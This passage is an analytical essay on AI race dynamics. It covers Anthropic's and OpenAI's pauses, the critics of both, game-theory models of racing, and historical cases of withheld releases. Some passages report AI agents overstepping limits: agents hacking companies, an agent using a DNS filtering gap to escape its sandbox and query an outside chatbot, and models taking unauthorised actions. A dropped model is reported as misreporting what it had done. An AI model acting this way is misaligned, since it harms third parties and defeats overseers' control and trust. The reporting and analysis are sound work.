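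The signatories don't ask anyone to slow down now, and they don't promise to use the tools once they exist. That probably made signing easier. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. It makes sense for people who run AI companies to petition a government for the ability to slow AI down if each of them would slow down only along with the rest. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

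The tools they want would deal with Irving's problem of ambiguous evidence. If inspectors could confirm that a rival had stopped a training run, a promise to stop when the rival stops would be credible. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave another reason for signing. He wanted to establish *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows coordination may be needed and knows that everyone else knows it. A manager who privately favours slowing down may keep quiet if she thinks her competitors would laugh at the idea. Schulman also wants companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

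### What Amodei offers and what he waits for

Amodei took up the phrase in September, after the attacks by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic took only one of his three steps alone, which was to embed outside evaluators in the company. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks, and called them the key to verifying any promise about pace. The other two steps, which would limit speed, had to wait for other parties to act, partly because some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

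Amodei's November essay has more detail, and Anthropic did more on its own. Amodei outlined a law with five parts. Developers would have to assess the risks of new frontier models, submit to testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, and accept embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait for a period before using a new model to improve future ones, and the government could block models that reached dangerous levels of capability without matching safeguards. States could go further in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

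By the start of December Anthropic had taken these steps without waiting for its rivals:

- It had begun working with embedded evaluators.
- It had delayed *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The aim was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports Amodei's statement that no particular incident had prompted this. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*.
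- It had adopted an experimental rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making future models more capable.
- It had moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and other safety work, while smaller research projects continued, as AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026) relates.

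Amodei wants a longer waiting period for everyone than he will accept for Anthropic alone. He suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days and let an agency lengthen the period, and he accepts 14 days for Anthropic in the meantime. He still rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If he means it, this is the one case in which he would stop whatever his rivals did, because the condition depends only on the technology.

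Lifland used a model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures would gain. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. For the waiting periods, Lifland assumed that developers would keep to them throughout rapid self-improvement.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
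| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In Lifland's model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so most of the six weeks isn't lost. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is measuring the delay against a company's lead, while Lifland is measuring its effect on when the technology arrives, and a delay can take away much of a company's lead while barely changing that date.

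Investors didn't seem to mind the sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but if the sacrifice raised the share price, it was not much of a costly signal.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be about to use its time and computing power for the later stages of training anyway. If so, the pause would change little or nothing. A reply pointed out that after such a public announcement, someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could also settle the matter if they were allowed to publish their findings.

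Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about AI risk, thinks the offer is pitiful. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that Anthropic can no longer stop. If nothing else advances during each wait, the 14-day rule would delay that AI by 6 × 14 = 84 days. His main complaint is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its rivals do. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally.

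Anthropic's possible reply, that the world gains nothing if a rival gets there on the old date, is weaker against a longer waiting period than against a full stop. The rule restricts only Anthropic's use of a new model in its own capabilities research, and the company can still sell the model or use it for safety work. Going from 14 days to 60 would slow Anthropic's later models without taking it out of the race, and Amodei doesn't explain why 14 days is as far as the company can go alone.

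### Whether the leader should set the pace

Amodei expects Anthropic's example to spread through what he calls a *race to the top*. When recruits tell him that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Restraint could spread this way without a treaty. Amodei also thinks a leading company does more to raise others' standards, which gives Anthropic a reason to stay in front.

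Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting story but objects to Anthropic racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety. He argues that this draws competitors into both the race on safety and the race to superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's own safety standards woefully inadequate. He also cites Amodei's admission that the method still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If it does, Anthropic could give up some speed and keep much of its influence.

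Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, objects to the leader having this role at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei believes what he writes. But Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei wrote it, and Karpf thinks Amodei's worries clearly came second to his commercial ambitions, since he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. (The sale went ahead in November and raised $81 billion.) Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly by requiring competitors to copy tests and audits it already carries out, and that Amodei will revise them if they ever hinder the company.

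Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would sit beside engineers who earn several times as much, and would either take a similar salary from the same funders or eventually apply for a job at the company. He compares this to the energy company Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose its fraud.

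The history of the Responsible Scaling Policy supports his prediction about revisions. His criticism of the evaluators is also convincing as long as the arrangement is voluntary, because Anthropic can end it. It is less convincing against the law Amodei outlined two months later, which would make the evaluators mandatory and let a government block a model. A proposal is also not necessarily bad because the leader gains from it. If the leader should not set the pace, a company in third place has no better claim to do so, which leaves the decision to governments, as Amodei largely agrees.

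Even a limit that slowed every project to the same pace would favour whichever was ahead when it began, because the projects would stay in the same order. A company in second place might agree that everyone is moving too fast and still prefer to take the lead before the limit starts.

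## How rivals respond when one project slows

Suppose the leading project is three months ahead of its only rival and stops work for six months. How much this delays the technology depends on how fast the rival moves once nobody is ahead of it.

If a project with a three-month lead pauses for six months and its rival keeps its old speed, the rival catches up after three months and leads for the next three. The frontier advances by three months' worth of progress instead of six, so the pause delays the technology by three months and leaves the former leader three months behind its rival.

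Now suppose that half of the rival's speed came from spillover, which ends as soon as the leader stops. The rival then makes only three months' progress in six months, just enough to catch up by the time the leader resumes. The frontier hasn't moved, so the technology is six months late.

Spillover would probably fade gradually, because the rival can go on copying what the leader has already done. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount of progress each month, and copying closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. If copying contributes *u* times as much as the follower's own research when the leader halts, the follower needs this long to catch up:

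lead × (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

In the example, *u* is 1, so the three-month lead lasts about 4.2 months. For the remaining 1.8 months, the rival is ahead and moves at half speed, so the technology is about five months late when the original leader restarts.

Gan applies the formula to rival countries, using the AI Futures Project's guesses that the follower is 4 to 8 months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. If the lead is six months, this implies that copying supplies about 80% of the follower's progress. The share is 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month one. Nobody has measured this share. Gan inferred it from the assumed catch-up time, so it holds only if that assumption is right. If 80% were right for companies that are one month apart, the leader could stop for about two months before a rival passed it.

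A leader can also slow down without stopping. In Gan's model, the leader stays in front if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which may be slow if the follower mostly copies. But the lead shrinks, leaving less room to pause later.

So far the rival has made no decisions. A real rival might cut its safety work to take advantage of the slowdown, or relax because it faces less pressure.

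### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The "enmity" *e* is 0 if teams don't care who wins, and 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster.

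The model's solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The team wins with probability 1/*n*, and if it does, the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that value is above 1, teams choose full safety.

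The other two cases have different formulas. With enmity at 1 and *μ* at 2, they give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, giving teams more information does too, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a new reason to cut corners. More teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With enmity at 0.5 and *μ* at 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

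When everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety equals its margin over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. This formalizes the argument that a lead allows a team to be safer. If the leader withdraws, the second team wins, and its safety depends on its margin over the third. Withdrawal therefore makes the outcome more dangerous if the second and third teams are closer together than the first and second were, and safer if they are further apart. The model assumes that all the teams have the same values, which people who want a careful company in front would deny.

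Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, studied states racing to use a dangerous military technology. They found that when capabilities are revealed, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close compete harder. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely.

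A leader's pause can therefore change a rival's behaviour just by closing the gap. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind and only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. If the leader pauses long enough for that to happen, the rival loses its reason for caution.

### When a rival eases off

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose only once and one of them always builds the AI, so the model can't be used to predict how a rival would react to a pause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closer to modeling that reaction. It starts with three identical companies that each use 50% of their computing power for capabilities research, and a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from an AI Futures Project scenario. When one company cuts its share to almost nothing, the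 other two respond by cutting theirs to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If all three had made the first company's cut, the risk would have fallen to 6%.

When one company slows down, each remaining company is more likely to win the commercial prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down too. But a company whose chance of winning rises from a third towards a half also benefits more from each month it gains, because extra speed changes its chance of winning most when the odds are even.

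Gan finds that when one company slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a company keeps by surviving without winning, where *N* is the number of companies. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. The multiple is 0 for two companies, 3 for three and 15 for five. A single rival therefore always slows down a little, but if one of five companies slows down, the other four could speed up. Companies in the model choose their speed only once, so they can't build trust by watching one another.

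Companies may also respond to better safety by racing harder. In Gan's study, when safety research became more productive for everyone, the companies sped up, which cancelled 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. This weakens the case for sharing safety methods with rivals, though most of the benefit remains.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed, and disaster can strike only while the most advanced AI is ahead of it. A company's profits grow at rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which roughly measures the risk in an all-out race:

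- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint isn't.
- Between that level and (1 − *g*)*α*, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is an equilibrium and unconditional racing isn't.

In the middle range, the same slowdown can end with both companies keeping to a safe pace or with the race resuming. In one example, a leader that is slightly ahead slows to the speed of safety research, and the follower races until it draws level, whichever equilibrium the companies are in. The follower's sprint doesn't prove that the restraint has failed, because a follower that intends to cooperate would sprint too. If the follower in this example will always race, the leader earns about 1.5% less by slowing than by racing from the start.

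Faster safety research makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it makes companies race harder in Gan's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies face no risk if they stay within a safe limit, which advances with safety research. The faster it advances, the less companies sacrifice by staying within it. In Gan's model, safety research lowers the danger at every speed, and companies use up part of that gain by going faster. Which model is more accurate probably depends on whether anyone can tell where the safe limit is.

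People behave somewhat as these models suggest. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed 2,888 choices by 338 people who played a mock AI race in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20% chance of being the last.

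The researchers' two preregistered predictions failed. Players took about as many risks when the maximum was 60% as when it was 90%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had done so, and players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead. These results give some hope that restraint can spread and that a rival will take fewer risks once it is ahead. But each player risked only their own winnings, whereas the main danger in the models is that one player ruins the game for both.

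### How much trust slowing requires

Suppose two projects each decide whether to slow down or race, and each gets these payoffs:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 7 | 4 |

Both projects do best if they slow together. If *q* is the chance that the rival slows, slowing is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 7*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 + 3*q*. Slowing is the better choice only if *q* is above 4/7, about 57%. A project that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of slowing will therefore race. If the rival reasons the same way, both race and each gets 4 instead of the 10 it would get if both slowed.

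Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be better even against a rival that was certain to slow, as it would be here if racing alone had a payoff of 12. A 2026 blog post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that people apply the prisoner's dilemma to AI too readily. Some executives have also talked as if they were in a stag hunt. When asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so." Amodei agreed, though neither answer committed them to anything.

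Whether a project should hold back when its rival does depends largely on how bad it would be to lose to a careful rival. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), racing lowers a country's safety from 1 to 0.85 but improves its chance of winning. Suppose this means a 15% chance of disaster if the country wins, and that racing raises its chance of winning from 50% to 73% against a rival that holds back. Racing is then worthwhile only if losing safely would forfeit more than about 47% of the value of winning. A government should therefore hold back if its rival does and it expects second place to be bearable, but not if it expects permanent subjugation.

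A project needs less trust in its rival if it can quickly notice that the rival is racing and resume. If this raises the payoff from slowing alone from 0 to 3, the trust threshold drops from 57% to 25%. This strengthens the case for Irving's plan to pause first and resume if nobody follows.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which uses an earlier model where stopping is permanent, found that seeing what a rival does can also tempt a company to wait for the rival to stop first. If each company sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If news travels too slowly, both may race until disaster, because the first to stop loses ground for too long before its rival responds. With faster news, each would prefer to stop only after learning that the other has.

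In the same model, a rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. If the companies have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate trust, somewhat better monitoring can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, because each company loses less by waiting for the other to stop, but still better monitoring restores it.

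These results can be reconciled with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safest, because the two concern different facts. A company that learns how capable a rival is may conclude that it has to hurry, but it may see no need to if it learns that the rival has stopped. Inspectors would therefore provide more useful information by confirming that a training run has ended without revealing how good the model is.

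### Why the number of projects matters

Trust becomes harder to achieve as the number of projects grows. If each of five projects has an independent 10% chance of going ahead regardless of what the others do, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59%, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. With ten projects, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises to 65%. In the stag hunt above, if a single racer is enough to spoil the result, a project with four rivals needs each of them to be about 87% likely to slow before slowing is its better choice.

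The projects aren't really independent. If they all relied on the same evidence and always made the same decision, the chance that any went ahead would stay at 10% however many there were. But if one project's decision to go ahead made the others follow, a 41% chance that somebody starts could become a 41% chance that everybody does. It also matters who goes ahead, because a project nine months behind the frontier can't advance it during the first nine months of the others' pause unless it speeds up.

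*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that when several people can each take an action alone, and each relies on their own judgment, somebody will take it more often than is best, even if they all want the common good. Suppose the action's true value is −1, and each person's estimate of that value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. One person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action beneficial. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is 58% with five people and 82% with ten.

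Whoever goes ahead is likely to be the person who most overestimates the benefits of doing so. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from a similar problem at auctions, the *winner's curse*, in which the highest bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Bostrom and his colleagues recommend a *principle of conformity*, by which people deciding whether to go ahead give weight to what the others have decided instead of relying only on their own judgment.

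Under the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic developers determine whether a dangerous technology gets built, since one willing builder is enough. If a single party had a veto, such as the only supplier of an essential machine, the most pessimistic judgment would prevail instead. Critics who act alone can also be subject to the curse. If any of fifty researchers could publish a dangerous method as a warning, the one who did would probably be the one who most underestimated the harm.

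*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that the unilateralist's curse isn't inevitable, because people who allow for their own fallibility can demand stronger evidence before acting when they see that everyone else has held back. Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends acting without general consent. That may well be right for most inventions and most dissent, since society can usually drop a bad idea after somebody has tried it, but this reasoning offers little support for acting alone when a mistake could kill everyone.

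In most economic models, more competitors lead to more haste. In Gan's model of companies, two competitors devote 11% of their computing power to capabilities research, three devote 50%, and four or five devote the maximum of 95%. The risk of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, and that above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching their goal has a negative expected value for them. So a rival may keep going without believing the technology is safe, or even expecting to benefit.

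This is awkward for critics who leave one company to found a more careful one, because they add a competitor. But the models treat all competitors as alike, so they omit any benefit from the newcomer's caution.

### What competition does to speed and quality in biology

Scientists who work out the structures of proteins also race to publish first. Their shared database, the Protein Data Bank, has objective measures of each structure's quality. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used it to test a theory that a scientist who spends longer on a project produces better work but is more likely to be beaten to publication. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so the theory predicts that scientists will rush them most and do them worst.

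To test this, Hill and Stein estimated each structure's scientific potential from what people could have known beforehand. Structures with higher potential attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster but with lower-quality results. Hill and Stein put the cost of improving these lower-quality structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the database opened in 1971.

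Promising proteins might be harder to work on, which could also explain the lower quality, so Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs make them care less about publishing first. The pattern was weaker among them, which suggests that much of the loss in quality came from the race. This also gives some support to the view that it matters who takes part, since scientists with different incentives worked differently in the same field.

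The scientists were racing for a fairly modest prize. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), a separate study, compared teams that won and lost races to publish the same structure. The losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, though they received less attention. If scientists cut corners for a prize that modest, a company that expects the winner to dominate the world economy could easily cut more.

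If fewer rivals mean less fear of losing, one team's withdrawal should let the others take more time. But Hill and Stein compared projects with more and less competition, and didn't observe what happened when a team withdrew. Nobody knows whether remaining teams that were already used to hurrying would slow down within weeks, or at all.

### Does a pause store up progress?

Belrose expected a sudden jump in progress when a pause ended, because developers could then use the chips they had gained during it. Gan's assumptions allow a rough estimate of how much of the pause this jump would undo. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. Gan also assumes that, without a pause, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists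 in every field.

Suppose everyone pauses for 12 months at the start of this period but keeps installing chips. When work resumes, research is twice as fast, and reaching the final stage takes about 11 months instead of 18. The final stage therefore arrives after about 23 months, only about five months later than it would have without the pause, and people have less time to react to each new model.

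A joint pause also becomes harder to police. Gan calculates that if the follower secretly resumed work at the start of a pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it resumed after two years of chip growth, it would need only 5.7 months, though the visible gap would be the same.

Five months is still a delay, and it would be longer if chip production slowed. Gan takes the growth of computing power as given, but companies buy chips partly to train new models, and they would probably buy fewer if they expected a long pause. If growth stopped altogether, the delay would be the full 12 months. Governments could also limit the size of training runs after a pause and raise the limit in stages, which would turn one large jump into smaller ones. For a company that pauses alone, the stored computing power is an advantage, because it can restart with more chips and regain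 some lost ground.

Safety research can also accumulate during a pause. In Gan's scenario, a year of it reduces the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. The chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% if both pause for a year and do safety research, and 29% if only the leader does. A leader that is far enough ahead therefore gets nearly all of the benefit in this scenario by pausing alone.

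That result assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's AI, for example by intervening against it. If both countries finish, even a joint two-year pause leaves the risk at 79%. Gan also tested a rule that makes the leader use older models for its research, much like the waiting period Amodei proposes. The rule cut the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 68%, but raised the total risk from 80% to 87% when the follower raced. The timing mattered, because the rule slowed the leader mostly near the end, when its models were most dangerous and the follower had time to catch up.

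## What rivals did when an AI developer held back

Outsiders can use models to estimate how rivals might respond to restraint, and they can also compare what competitors did after an AI company held back. In most of these cases the company delayed a release, and in only a few did it delay the research itself.

### Releases held back before 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible prose. It withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for spam, impersonation and fake news. It first published a description of the method and a small version of the model, then larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

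Other groups built similar models during the nine months that OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2. In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI described Grover, a model of the same size that could both write fake news and detect it. By August, the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. That month, six months after OpenAI began withholding GPT-2, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a rough copy of the full model that anyone could download. They said it took about $50,000 worth of computing.

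Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had copied GPT-2 and would release it, but changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. He wanted AI developers to be able to trust one another to hold back if a dangerous model came along. He gave up little, because his copy turned out to be much weaker than the original. In 2020 he helped found EleutherAI, which later released open models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI's restraint had persuaded one person for a while, but it didn't slow the research, because OpenAI kept working and in May 2020 described GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2.

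Google described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but kept both from the public. Two of the engineers who worked on them, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed Google to let outsiders use the technology. Executives refused because it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness, as Kruppa and Schechner reported in *How Google Became Cautious of AI and Gave Microsoft an Opening* (2023). Both engineers left in 2021 to found Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google opened Bard in March 2023. Bard at first ran on a version of LaMDA, which Google had first shown 22 months earlier.

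Of all these cases, Google's caution may have delayed AI the most. ChatGPT set off a rush of investment, and if releasing LaMDA in May 2021 would have done the same, Google delayed that rush by 18 months. But LaMDA might have drawn little attention, as the chatbot BlenderBot 3 did when Meta opened it to Americans in August 2022. Safety also wasn't Google's only reason to wait, since a chatbot that made things up could have hurt its search business.

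Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. The company says in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and began to offer it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It released Claude in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 the previous August, so the most advanced models had kept improving while Anthropic waited.

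By holding back an early Claude, Anthropic may have postponed the public race by a few months, if that release would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did. But its caution didn't calm its rivals. According to Roose's *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023), OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did partly because some people there worried that another company would upstage them with a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. Google and Anthropic were both holding back chatbots, but OpenAI couldn't count on either of them to continue, and Anthropic hadn't publicly said that it was waiting.

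### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then checked whether each one could safely resume.

On August 7 OpenAI also slowed work on its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyberattack ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for successful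 attempts at a task. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI continued much of its work, including smaller training runs and tests, and moved its safety and alignment research to the new secure environments first. It had released GPT-6 Astra by September 11, less than five weeks after announcing that it would slow the model down.

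The next pause began on September 20. An agent that was supposed to practise searching found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's safety measures, reports that a monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run.

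According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. It kept running ChatGPT and the service it sells to developers. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, adds that OpenAI abandoned the affected training run and planned to start a new one with more alignment work. If so, the incident set OpenAI back by more than the 11 days of the pause, because it also lost any progress made in that run.

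OpenAI used the pause to have teams of its agents attack their own restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training resumed. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the exercise also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on, and that Brotli's developers have since published corrected versions. The pause therefore benefited people outside OpenAI, probably including its competitors.

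The new safeguards may slow OpenAI for longer than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the model use it covers. If all of its research needed this extra computing power, the same chips would support 1/1.2, or 83%, as much research as before. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so OpenAI's research would slow by about 9% and lose about a month every year. The real loss should be smaller, since monitoring covers only part of the research. Even losing a third of a month each year would nearly match repeating the September pause annually.

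### What the other companies released

The table lists OpenAI's decisions alongside its rivals' releases in the same weeks. For some rival models, the date given is a day when the model had already appeared in a ranking, so the release may have been slightly earlier.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 to 18 | Slows Astra and discloses a two-week pause in reinforcement learning | |
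| About September 1 | | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is available |
| By September 11 | Releases GPT-6 Astra | |
| September 20 to October 1 | Pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | |
| September 28 | Drops GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | |
| October 23 | Announces that training has resumed | Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| By October 27 | | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads the Intelligence Index |
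| By mid-November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon are available |

Rivals kept releasing models, and Google's best score on the Intelligence Index rose from 50 to 60 in three weeks. These releases don't show that rivals took advantage of OpenAI's difficulties, because a frontier model takes months to train and test. Anthropic had probably done most of the work on Claude Opus 5.5 before September 20, and would have released it at about the same time if OpenAI had never paused. A company that wanted to speed up could have moved chips or staff to its next model, but the results might not appear until 2027.

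Rivals also had little time to respond. OpenAI announced the September pause on the 25th, five days after it began, and resumed training six days after the announcement. It did not publicly say that the pause had ended until October 23. For about three weeks, a competitor that relied on OpenAI's announcements could have believed that OpenAI was still paused. A company that had promised to hold back for as long as OpenAI did would have needed better information than these announcements.

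OpenAI hadn't asked anyone to make such a promise. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company would not resume until it was confident that it had "additional safeguards" in place. This condition concerned OpenAI's own systems and did not depend on what rivals did. According to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman had talked to staff two weeks earlier about arranging a voluntary pause with other companies. No joint pause had been arranged by the time OpenAI paused in response to a break in its security.

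Siddiqui also notes that GPT-6 Astra was so popular that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan to save computing power. A company short of chips gives up less by pausing training, at least if it can use the same chips to serve customers. OpenAI had good safety reasons to stop, but if chips had been plentiful, its pauses would be stronger evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices.

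Anthropic did slow down in the same months. It had paused some training by the start of September, after its own models took unauthorised actions, and 北京商报 reports that it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability. Both companies had recently discovered that their agents could get out of test environments, so each could have slowed down independently in response, or restraint may have spread from one to the other.

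OpenAI has tried to turn its own practice into a rule for others. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Such a rule could slow rivals more than the example of OpenAI's 11-day pause does, since they would have to stop and produce the documentation whether or not that example persuaded them. But Karpf's complaint about Amodei's proposals applies here too, since the rule would make competitors copy what OpenAI already does.

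### The model that OpenAI dropped

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. It was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

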